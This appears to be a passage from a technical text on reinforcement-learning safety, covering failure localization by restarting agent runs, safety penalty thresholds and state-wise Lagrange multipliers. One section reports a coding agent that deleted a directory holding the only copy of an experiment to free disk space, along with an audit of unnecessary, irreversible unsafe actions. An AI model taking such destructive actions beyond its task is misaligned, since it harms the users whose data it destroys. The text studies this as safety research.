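Four steps before death, the A3C agent's margin was already far below its average, while the APE-X agent's was still close to normal. Four steps of a video game pass in well under a second, so even the A3C agent's earlier drop leaves a person little time to react.

For the A3C agent, 47 percent of deaths came directly after a decision whose proxy value was in the highest 5 percent, meaning the lowest margins. The share was 22 percent for APE-X, and chance would give 5 percent. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5 percent of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses, but no supervisor took part in the experiment. It may also be too late for any action to help by the last decision before death.

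### Restarting a failed run from its own steps

Random actions show how much harm a mistake would do, but one can also measure the harm done by the agent's actual decisions by restarting it from successive points in a failed run and seeing how often it still succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with a coding agent built on the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs real software and tests are used to check whether the repair works.

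Write $S_t$ for the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step $t$ with the steps it has left out of 100. Shen and colleagues call this the prefix value. The drop at a step is

$$\Delta_t = S_{t-1} - S_t.$$

In a failed run, $S_t$ ends at zero, so the drops add up to the success probability at the start. If that probability was 0.5 and one step has a drop of 0.3, that step accounts for 60 percent of the loss. A negative drop marks a partial recovery.

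The agent first attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68 percent of the runs. Shen and colleagues studied failures only from the 21 tasks it had solved between two and six times. The probability of success has little room to fall on tasks the agent almost never solves, while failures on tasks it almost always solves are rare accidents, and the curve stays near 1 until late in the run.

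To restart a run, the software opens a fresh copy of the task, repeats the recorded commands and checks that each result matches the recording. If every result matches, the software gives the agent its recorded history and lets it continue with new random choices. It discards the run at the first mismatch, which happened in about a quarter of the runs, usually because a command printed something random.

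Restarting many times from every step would cost too much, so the search proceeds in stages:

- It makes eight restarts at every fifth step up to step 50 and at every tenth step after that.
- Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between two of these points, it tests the steps in between.
- It raises the number of restarts to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
- It looks for the point of no return, the first step after which the upper confidence limit on the success probability stays below 15 percent. At 24 restarts, no successes are enough to pass and one success is not.

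The final set contained 47 failed runs. Each curve had about 24 measured points and took 331 restarts on average, 55 of which were used only to test the judges described below.

Three controls checked the method. Restarts from step 0 had success rates consistent with the original runs in all five cases tested. Repeating the set of eight restarts at each of 30 points gave a median difference in success rate of zero, although one pair differed by 0.38. The last control gave the agent a full 100 steps after each restart, to separate the effect of bad decisions from that of lost time. This moved the largest drop in success rate to a later step in four of ten runs, so some of the apparent damage came from having fewer steps left. Of all restarts, 31 percent ended because the agent ran out of steps.

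### What the curves look like

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop in the chance of success made up at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the loss was spread over many steps. The largest drop typically came a little over a quarter of the way through, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first change to the code. One agent, working on a spacing bug in a plotting library, had read the relevant part of the program but decided that the fault lay elsewhere, so it ran a harmless search. The number of successful restarts fell from 9 of 32 before that search to 0 of 32 after it.

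The exact location of the largest drop is less certain than this case suggests. When Shen and colleagues simulated their search on the measured curves, it found the correct step only 28 percent of the time and came within three steps 47 percent of the time. They consider the point of no return more reliable because it uses a confidence limit at each point instead of a comparison between neighbouring steps. However, success after the point of no return is unlikely rather than impossible. In two runs that point is step 0, before the agent had done anything, yet the same agent had solved both of those tasks in two of its eight original attempts.

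### Readers against restarts

A person or a language model usually looks for the fault in a failed run by reading the recording and naming the first mistake. Shen and colleagues asked four models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, to judge the same 47 failures. The models named a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Only 7 of the 162 labels fell on the largest drop, while 67 came before it and 88 after it, including 43 after the point of no return. The two GPT-6 models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

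Because the largest drop is hard to locate, a better test is to measure the drop at the step a judge named. Shen and colleagues did this for 95 labelled steps, with at least 16 restarts on each side. The success rate did not fall at 64 of these steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. Sixteen restarts would seldom miss a large drop but can miss a small one, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.18 when the success rate is near one half.

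A human annotator did little better, placing 2 of 23 labels on the largest drop. This suggests that readers and restarts measure different things. The judges' instructions define an error as a step that is wrong given the evidence the agent had. If the agent makes the same error in almost every attempt, its success probability already accounts for that error, so the curve hardly moves when it happens. Some of the 67 early labels may therefore mark real errors that restarts cannot detect.

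Shen and colleagues also calculated how much a controller would gain by abandoning a run and restarting. Restarting at the best measured point raised expected success from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 3 to 8 points. But the calculation assumes that a controller with the measured curve never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, while the judges' results include the losses from such interruptions. On the failed runs alone, restarting at the label of either GPT-6 model gave 32 percent success, compared with 29 percent for the measured point, so those two models' losses came from false alarms on successful runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 did poorly even on the failed runs, with 16 and 12 percent, because they often named a late step or none.

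### A verifier trained on labelled steps

Judges might do better with training. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs of coding, computer-use and science agents in which people had marked the first mistake. Six large models matched the human label in at most 27 percent of failed software runs and 32 percent of failed computer-use runs. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, to label each step as correct or incorrect, and report that it locates the first mistake more accurately than the large models.

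Scout's training has to account for how rare mistakes are. In a run with 95 correct steps and 5 incorrect ones, a model that calls every step correct recognises 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the incorrect ones. Averaging those two rates would give this useless model a decent score of 0.5, so Rahman and colleagues multiply them instead, which gives zero. They also add a smaller reward for a correct verdict on the whole run, because otherwise the model would learn nothing from a failed run until it had found at least one mistake.

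Once trained, Scout needs only the recording, with no simulator or restarts, so it can handle the quarter of runs that Shen and colleagues had to discard. But it learns to reproduce human labels, which rarely coincided with the measured drops. Shen and colleagues did not include Scout in their ranking, so it is unclear how well it would find those drops.

Scout's most striking result also comes from scoring whole attempts, which is a different skill from finding the faulty step in one. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at each task raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computer tasks, from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. The two papers do agree that many failures have no single decisive step. Rahman and colleagues put the share at about 43 percent of failed runs, and Shen and colleagues found gradual losses in 30 of 47.

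Labels can still help train agents. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) have a large model read a small web agent's failed run and identify the earliest action that led to the failure. The large model then rewrites the agent's responses from that step onwards, and the small agent trains on the corrected run. On a web-browsing benchmark, one small agent reached 41.1 percent success, compared with 30.4 percent for the best alternative method. The improvement reflects both the choice of step and the rewriting, so it is only indirect evidence that the large model found the right step.

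### The curve depends on who continues

A restart shows what the policy under study would do next, not what is possible. For example, suppose the robot goes from the start to the junction, then onto the ledge, and falls. The table gives the probability of finishing safely from each point under each policy that might continue the run.

| Point in the run | Learned policy continues | Safest policy continues |
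|---|---|---|
| Start A | 0.77 | 0.941 |
| Junction B | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Ledge L | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fall | 0 | 0 |

With the learned policy, the curve does not drop between the junction and the ledge because the policy always takes the ledge, so its chances at the junction already include that choice. The whole drop comes at the fall, which is bad luck in this example. With the safest policy, the curve drops by 0.19 at the step onto the ledge, which is the excess risk of the bad decision. Restarting a policy from its own run can reveal a mistake it makes sometimes, but not one it makes every time.

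A weak policy causes another error by making recoverable states look lost. Suppose a better policy would step back from the ledge without falling 95 percent of the time, but a partly trained policy never steps back and finishes safely only 10 percent of the time. With enough restarts of the partly trained policy, the ledge would count as a point of no return under the 15 percent rule.

Shen and colleagues define the prefix value relative to the agent and its budget, which is the right choice for a controller that has to manage that agent. Each curve uses the agent that produced the run, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the lost runs a stronger agent could have rescued. They also repeated the experiment with a weaker agent, which solved 34 percent of its runs. Many of this agent's states counted as lost only because it was slow. Of its restarts, 58 percent ran out of steps, and giving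 it a full budget moved the largest drop later in all ten runs tested.

An engineer can reduce the problem by letting a stronger agent continue from the same states. If the stronger agent often succeeds from a state, that state was recoverable, and the fault lies in what the original policy did afterwards. If it fails too, the state may be unrecoverable, or the agent may not be strong enough. A poor reference policy creates the same ambiguity in measurements of avoidable risk.

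### Counting violations instead of failures

If the tester records violations instead of task success, the restart curve shows policy risk. It rises towards 1 in a run that ends in a violation, and a sudden rise marks the step that made the violation likely. Criticality can likewise be measured as the increase in risk caused by $n$ random actions. The safety margin is then the largest number of random actions that keeps this increase below, say, 1 percentage point.

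The violation curve can look very different from the success curve, because failing a task and violating a safety rule are separate events. A coding agent that runs out of steps has failed, but it may have done no harm. An agent that completes its task but causes harm is more worrying. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A success curve might rise at the deletion, since the agent now had room to finish, while a violation curve would jump to 1.

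Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions of this kind, in both solved and failed runs. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. The audit used a keyword search to find candidates and language models to judge them, so it counts violations but does not measure which earlier steps made them likely. The two judging models also disagreed more about safety than about anything else. Nishiyama and colleagues did intervene and count collisions, but they always rewound by two seconds, which tests one moment instead of tracing the risk through the run.

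When a violation doesn't end the run, the probability of at least one violation stays at 1 whatever the agent does next, so a curve of that probability can't show whether later steps were dangerous too. A tester can instead track the expected total penalty, which is the penalty already incurred plus the penalty expected from that point on. Without the part already incurred, the curve would fall after each violation, as if the agent had recovered.

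The curve also takes many more runs to estimate when violations are rare. As with the robot's detour, a tester needs about 300 safe runs to rule out a risk of 1 percent, so a curve with 24 points needs more than 7,000 runs if each point is tested this way. A run that ends in a rare violation also resembles the failures that Shen and colleagues excluded, which were on tasks the agent almost always solves. The risk in such a run may stay close to zero until just before the end, and 32 restarts would be too few to detect an early step that raised it from 0.1 to 1 percent.

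## The smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe

When a policy keeps choosing a dangerous route, the cause may be its training or its reward. If the walking robot's penalty for falling is too small, the ledge is the best choice, and more training won't change that. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the penalty for each of the detour's five extra steps is 0.1, and the penalty for a fall is $P$. The expected reward is $0.8 - 0.2P$ for the ledge and $0.99 - 0.5 - 0.01P$ for the detour. The detour is better only if $P$ exceeds $0.31/0.19$, or about 1.63.

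This threshold is the reward gained by taking the risk, divided by the added probability of a violation. If the ledge had a risk of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise to 49, because the robot would incur the penalty in only one extra run out of a hundred.

The calculation requires the risk and reward of every route. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) instead derives a penalty, called the Minmax penalty, that is large enough for any rewards within known limits. The theory covers tasks without discounting in which every run ends in a safe or an unsafe state. A policy counts as safe if, from every starting state, no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. A safe policy's risk may therefore still be well above zero.

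### Controllability and diameter

Controllability, $C$, describes how much the choice of policy affects safety. For two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, find the state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. $C$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies:

$$C = \min_{\pi_1 \neq \pi_2}\,\max_s\,\big|P_s^{\pi_1}(\text{safe}) - P_s^{\pi_2}(\text{safe})\big|.$$

In the robot example, the ledge and the detour differ most at the junction, so $C$ is 0.19. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.

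If $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the task, the Minmax penalty is

$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

The penalty is a negative reward that replaces the agent's usual reward when it enters an unsafe state. A run lasts at most $D$ steps on average, so a risky policy can earn at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ more than a safe one, not counting the penalty. In the state where the two policies differ most, the risky policy also raises the probability of a violation by at least $C$. A penalty of size $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D/C$ therefore cancels any possible gain.

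*ROSARL* proves that every optimal policy is safe if the reward at unsafe states is below $\bar{R}_{\min}$, and that the optimal policy is unsafe if that reward is above $\bar{R}_{\min}$.

The definition of $C$ has to change for the formula to work in general. If a robot has two equally safe routes to its goal, $C$ is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Comparing the safest policies only with less safe ones avoids this. In a task without randomness, $C$ is then 1, which matches the value Nangue Tasse and colleagues give.

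### A chain of four states

Their example is a chain in which the agent starts at $s_0$, next to an unsafe state $s_1$. The goal $s_3$ is two steps away, through $s_2$. Every step earns −1, and the agent receives 0 once it has stopped in an end state. Without randomness, the safe route earns −2. If entering $s_1$ earns −1, the agent does best by going straight there. It prefers the safe route only if entering $s_1$ earns less than −2. The formula gives the same threshold, since $D = 2$, $C = 1$ and the rewards range from −1 to 0.

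Now suppose each move goes wrong with probability $p$, so the first move may lead to the wrong neighbour and each attempt to leave $s_2$ may fail. Leaving $s_2$ takes $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average, so going through it earns $-1 - 1/(1-p)$. The agent prefers $s_2$ to $s_1$ only if entering $s_1$ earns less than that.

| $p$ | Exact threshold | $D$ | $C$ | Minmax penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
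| 0.25 | −2.33 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 0.4 | −2.67 | 2 | 0.2 | −10 |
| 0.9 | −11 | 10 | 0.8 | −12.5 |

More randomness requires a larger penalty here because the agent may be stuck at $s_2$ for a long time, losing 1 per step, and a violation would end the run sooner. The formula always gives a large enough penalty, but with randomness the penalty is larger than necessary. At $p = 0.25$, a reward of −3 at $s_1$ is enough to make the best policy safe, although the second half of the theorem implies that it isn't.

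That half fails even without randomness if the safe goal is closer than the unsafe state. Suppose a robot starts one step from its goal, and the only other exit is a one-way corridor that ends in a drop after three steps. Each step costs 1. The formula gives −3, because $D = 3$ and $C = 1$. But the best policy avoids the corridor even if the drop carries no penalty, because two steps along it already cost more than reaching the goal.

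A weaker and more plausible claim is that, with a smaller penalty, some reward function would make the best policy unsafe. In a workshop poster also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty this way, as the smallest penalty that works regardless of the task's rewards. They replace the exact formula with lower and upper bounds that use $D$ and $C$, and state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

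### Learning the penalty during training

Computing $C$ and $D$ exactly requires comparing all policies in all states. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty from the agent's own value estimates, which predict the total future reward from each state. Their algorithm works as follows:

- It stores the lowest and highest reward seen so far, and the lowest and highest value estimate. All four start at 0.
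- At each step, it updates these extremes with the latest reward and the value estimate of the current state. It also counts the extreme rewards as value estimates.
- It subtracts the highest value from the lowest. If the values range from −2 to 1, the result is −3.
- If the next state is unsafe, it replaces the reward with this number. The agent then learns from the step as usual.

The algorithm uses the range of the value estimates in place of $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ and omits the division by $C$, which makes no difference if $C$ is 1. In random environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to rise by itself, because each accidental violation lowers the value estimates, which widens their range.

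The penalty can stop rising too early, as the robot example shows. With exact value estimates, the algorithm's maximum is the reward of 1 for reaching the goal and its minimum is the reward of −0.1 for a step on the detour, so the penalty is $1 - (-0.1) = 1.1$. On the bad patch C, where half the runs end in a fall, the value is then $0.5 - 0.5 \times 1.1 = -0.05$. This doesn't lower the minimum, so the penalty stays at 1.1, below the threshold of 1.63, and the ledge remains the best choice.

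Errors in the estimates can raise the penalty by the missing amount. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, six falls in a row at C would lower the estimate there to about −0.66 and raise the penalty above 1.63. The penalty would then stay above 1.63, because the stored extremes never shrink.

For the same reason, a single bad estimate has a permanent effect. If an untrained network once gives a state a value of −500, the penalty is at least 500 for the rest of training, even if the estimate is soon corrected. This penalty is still large enough to make the best policy safe, but it can make learning that policy much slower.

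In the later paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the same rule and set the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values. They point out that this works with any underlying learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

### Lava and Safety Gym

The first experiment in the 2023 paper used a small grid in which an agent walks around a wall to a goal while avoiding lava. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent slips with probability 0.25 and takes a random action instead of the one it chose. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained it for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

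Compared with fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the learned penalty gave a low failure rate without the longest training times. Small fixed penalties produced policies that often ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. As the slip probability increased from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes. The failure rate still rose, because the agent starts next to the lava and some slips are unavoidable.

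The second experiment used a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. Any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their penalty to TRPO, a standard training method, and compared the result with three baselines over ten training runs:

- plain TRPO;
- TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a weight on the cost during training;
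- CPO, which limits the expected cost at each update.

The last two had a cost limit of zero. The paper plots the failure rates but doesn't list the numbers. All three baselines earned high rewards but kept crashing relatively often, while the learned penalty led to far fewer failures but lower rewards.

The experiment shows that a collision reward of −1 was too weak for plain TRPO. Because none of the baselines used a large fixed penalty, it does not show that the algorithm finds a better penalty than a few manual trials would. In a simpler task with one large hazard, random slips had little effect on the failure rate.

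The results were weaker on the original version of the task, where a collision doesn't end the episode. The learned penalty still led to fewer violations than the baselines, but the robot struggled to collect rewards while avoiding hazards. The theory doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that a violation ends the episode. It also treats all violations as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty by severity, so that breaking a vase is penalized less than hitting a baby.

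### Telling a small penalty from poor training

The first half of the theorem suggests a way to diagnose violations, though this is an inference and not a result in *ROSARL*. If the penalty is above the threshold, the best policy has the minimum risk. A policy that still enters unsafe states must be imperfectly trained, or the risk must be unavoidable, like the risk at C. A larger penalty would fix neither problem. The formula overestimates the threshold, so any penalty above the formula's value is also above the exact threshold. If the penalty is below the formula's value, the diagnosis is inconclusive because the penalty could be on either side of the exact threshold.

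Engineers seldom know $C$ and $D$, but if they have a safer reference policy, they can compare its average total reward, including penalties, with that of the learned policy. With a penalty of 1, the robot earns 0.6 by the ledge and 0.48 by the detour. The learned policy takes the route with the higher reward, so the penalty is too small. With a penalty of 5, the robot earns −0.2 by the ledge and 0.44 by the detour. The detour already has the higher reward, so the problem is in the training. As with avoidable risk, the comparison is less conclusive when the reference scores lower, because a faster safe policy might still earn more than the learned one.

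### Policies that keep some randomness

Another possible cause is that some training methods deliberately keep the policy random. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method, rewards the agent for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions. The temperature, $\alpha$, controls the size of this bonus. The best policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value, including future bonuses.

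This probability is never zero, even for an action that leads to certain failure. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) therefore shows that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a safe action and a fatal one, and the safe action is worth 10 more. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks the fatal action about once in 22,000 decisions, and at a temperature of 4, about once in 13.

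Massiani and colleagues prove two weaker guarantees for tasks with finitely many states and no randomness in the environment. For any $\delta > 0$, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each fatal action below $\delta$. A penalty above some finite threshold also makes the policy's most likely action safe in every state. An earlier result shows that, without the entropy bonus, a large enough penalty gives the same best policies as a strict ban on violations.

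The limit $\delta$ applies to each decision, so small risks can still add up over a run, as they did for the robot that rushed through ten doorways. The required penalty also rises with the temperature. Massiani and colleagues found that, in a grid with a cliff, any fixed penalty eventually became too small as the temperature increased.

Discounting also raises the threshold. If the penalty applies only when the failure occurs, the minimum penalty can grow exponentially with the number of steps between when failure becomes inevitable and when it occurs. At a discount factor of 0.95, twenty such steps make the required penalty about 2.8 times as large.

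A higher temperature can still make the most likely actions safer under disturbances, because the bonus favours states with many safe options. Massiani and colleagues trained policies to lean a pendulum as close as possible to an angle that the available force was too weak to hold, with a penalty of 90 for falling past horizontal. They then tested the policies by always taking the most likely action and adding random disturbances of up to half the maximum control force. Policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16 percent of episodes on average, and those trained at 0.5 did so in practically all. The safer policies kept the pendulum more upright and earned less reward. On a hopping robot, high temperatures sometimes produced a policy that stood still.

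To find the cause of violations, an engineer can test the policy once with its random choices and once with only its most likely actions. If the violations disappear in the second test, the randomness caused them, and the engineer can deploy the policy so that it always takes the most likely action.

### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

Small and large penalties can produce very different results, as Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) show in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC policies with a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for each unsafe step. These policies were baselines for their own method, PS2-RL, which adjusts each action so that a backup policy can still return the system to a safe region.

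Both tasks reward the agent for following a path that leaves the safe area. In the first, the path swings 2.5 metres to each side of the centre, but the simulated vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of it. In the second, a quadrotor drone's path is a vertical loop that rises above a 3-metre ceiling. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies for each method and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes.

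| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Vehicle | Penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 0 |
| Vehicle | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 0 |
| Drone | Penalty 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Drone | Penalty 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| Drone | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m | 0 |

The reward function explains the vehicle's violations with the small penalty. At the widest point of the curve, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres from the path. The reward function divides this distance by 1.8, squares it and multiplies it by 50, which subtracts about 7.6 from the reward per step. Leaving the lane subtracts only 1 per step, so the penalty is far too small and more training would not have helped.

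The large penalty made the vehicle safe but doubled its position error. PS2-RL was just as safe, yet it followed the path more closely and had smaller average speed and heading errors, so safety alone doesn't explain the larger position error. The PS2-RL policy would have scored better under the same reward and penalty, which means the heavily penalized policy was not the best one available. Poor training can therefore make a policy too cautious as well as unsafe. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make training with neural networks numerically unstable, which may partly explain the poor result here.

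The drone with the large penalty still flew above the ceiling in about one episode in a thousand. PS2-RL never did, and Yun and colleagues used the same method to choose starting states for both, so these violations were probably avoidable. The penalty was 1,000 for every step above the ceiling, and the largest violation was only 4 millimetres, too little to improve the tracking much. Imperfect training is therefore the most likely cause, and raising the penalty to 10,000 would probably not have removed the violations.

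## A separate penalty weight for every state

Yun and colleagues picked their penalties of 1 and 1,000 by hand. Many safe training methods instead adjust the penalty as they go, using a Lagrange multiplier. This is a weight on the safety constraint that rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls, though never below zero, while the policy keeps it. Let $J_r$ be the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit on that cost. The policy learns to maximise

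$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d),$$

and the training algorithm regularly updates the weight $\lambda$ by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 35 and a step size of 0.01, one update adds 0.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a price for breaking the constraint, which the algorithm learns.

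A single constraint on the whole run needs only one weight, but it limits only the average risk across starting points. Suppose the walking robot starts nine runs out of ten on open ground, where the risk of a fall is 0.02, and the tenth at junction B. If it always takes the ledge from B, where the risk is 0.2, its average risk is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.038$. This is within a limit of 0.1, so the weight stays at zero, although the risk from B is twice the limit.

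A state-wise constraint applies the limit to every state separately, so each state needs its own weight $\lambda(s)$. There are usually too many states for a table, so a multiplier network takes the state as input and outputs the weight. A map of these weights might show in which states some policy could meet the limit. A cost critic can't show this because it estimates only the risk of the current policy.

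### How to read a weight

The reading comes from a condition called complementary slackness. Once the policy and the weights have reached their best values,

$$\lambda(s)\,\big(V(s) - d\big) = 0$$

in every state where the limit can be met, so either the weight is zero or the risk is exactly at the limit. The update rule shows why:

- If the risk is below the limit, every update lowers the weight until it reaches zero. The constraint is not binding there.
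- A positive weight can stay constant only if the risk equals the limit. Safety is then costing reward, because the policy could earn more under a looser limit.
- If the risk is above the limit under every policy, every update raises the weight, and it grows forever.

The next table applies this to three possible starting states for the robot, with a limit of 0.1 on the risk of a fall from each. The numbers are invented. As in the penalty example, the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.5 for the extra steps if it takes the detour.

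| State | Lowest possible risk | Risk under the best policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Junction B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.63 |
| Bad patch C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Grows without limit |

At the junction, the best policy takes the ledge in 47 percent of runs, which brings the risk to exactly 0.1. The weight there equals the threshold in the penalty example, since at this weight the two routes are equally good. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 would earn the robot about 0.016 more reward. At C, with a step size of 0.1, each update adds $0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.04$ to the weight, so it reaches 2 after 50 updates and 40 after 1,000.

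A positive weight can fall on a state where the policy makes no choice. Suppose the robot can also start at A, with the same risk limit of 0.1. The risk at A is $0.9\,V(B) + 0.05$, which stays within the limit only if the risk at B is at most 0.056. The limit at B is then no longer binding, so its weight falls to zero. The positive weight is now at A, where the robot has nothing to decide.

### Feasible Actor-Critic

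*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) introduced multiplier networks for this purpose. Its method, FAC, trains the policy, a cost critic and the multiplier network together. The exact calculation would sum over all the states where the limit can be met, but nobody knows those states in advance, so FAC averages over sampled states instead.

Ma and colleagues first trained three simulated walking robots with a speed limit. FAC kept the average speed within the limit on all three and earned the highest reward. They then used two Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot collects bonuses among obstacles and at most 10 percent of its steps may be unsafe. The three baselines (CPO and two methods with a single multiplier) limit only the average cost.

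| Task | Method | Reward | Unsafe steps | Episodes over the limit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
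| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

On Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian's policies met the limit on average, but 47 of 100 episodes exceeded it. Far fewer of FAC's episodes did, but FAC also had a much lower average cost and the lowest reward on both tasks. Some of its advantage may therefore come from greater caution overall rather than from placing the weights in the right states.

Later comparisons differ on how much the network helps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, found that FAC had a lower share of unsafe steps than a single multiplier on five of six tasks. The largest difference was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, at 1.1 percent compared with 27.2 percent. But in the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), adding a multiplier network made the reward steadier but raised the cost, most clearly for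 the Swimmer and Ant robots. The two studies used the network in different training algorithms, which may explain the different results.

The evidence that the weights identify impossible states is much weaker. Ma and colleagues show six annotated frames, three from one episode of each Safety Gym task, but no map of the weights. They treat any weight above 2 as infinite. In the Point-Button episode, the weight is above 2 when moving blocks are close to the robot. The robot turns away and waits, and the weight drops quickly once a block moves away. It stays positive while the robot steers around fixed obstacles and reaches zero on the clear stretch before the goal.

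This sequence is plausible, but it doesn't show that the first state was impossible. The robot got out by waiting, as one would also expect if a safe policy had existed all along. Even if every policy has some collisions from a state, that state can still be feasible, because the limit on unsafe steps translates into a limit of 10 on the expected discounted cost, and only one policy needs to stay within it.

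The cut-off of 2 is a rule of thumb. Ma and colleagues took it from the average ratio between two gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in the policy affects the reward and the cost. These effects balance at the best policy, so the ratio indicates the typical size of a finite weight. A state's weight can exceed the cut-off if staying safe there sacrifices an unusually large amount of reward. If the ledge had a risk of 0.02 and the limit were 0.015, the junction's weight would be 49, even though the detour meets the limit.

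### A driving planner

Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) apply the same reading to motorway driving in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, which they presented at a conference in 2023 and posted online in December 2025. In their planner, a learned policy proposes a new path and a conventional optimiser refines it. The optimiser searches only near the path it starts from, so on its own it can miss a better manoeuvre, such as passing a car on the other side.

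The cost function uses a handwritten safety index, which rises when another vehicle is close or approaching fast. The policy incurs a cost if a dangerous index fails to fall or a safe one becomes dangerous. Fischer and colleagues treat a state as safe if its weight is zero, on the boundary if the weight is nonzero but finite, and unsafe if it is infinite. In practice, they count a weight as infinite when it exceeds a threshold they chose but don't report.

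They tested the planner in 1,000 simulated episodes for each traffic density. The table shows the share in which the car had a collision or left the road.

| Traffic | Learned policy alone | Optimiser alone | Combined planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30.8% | 62.5% | 21.5% |
| Dense | 54.0% | 78.8% | 35.3% |

The combination clearly helps, but the planner still fails in a fifth of its runs in light traffic, which is far from safe. The results also provide little evidence for or against this reading of the weights, because the weights shape the policy during training but the planner does not use them while driving. Fischer and colleagues could easily have tested whether the weight had passed the threshold before each collision in the failed episodes, but they report no such test.

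### Why the weights swing

Even a single multiplier tends to swing up and down during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The usual update adds up past violations, so it responds late. The weight keeps rising while the policy is unsafe. When the policy becomes safe, the weight is too high and takes many updates to come down, which makes the policy too cautious. The weight then falls too low. Stooke and colleagues damp the swings by adding terms for the current violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the same problem.

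A network makes the swings worse, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe three causes:

- Networks generalise between similar states, so an excessive weight at a hazard spreads to safe states nearby.
- As the policy changes, so do the states it visits. The network can then forget the correct weight for a hazard that the agent has stopped visiting.
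- The usual update changes the network's parameters, and the resulting change in each state's weight can differ from the step the theory calls for.

In their 2022 comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the multiplier's learning rate could severely damage performance, especially with FAC, so they recommend setting it far below the policy's learning rate.

### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

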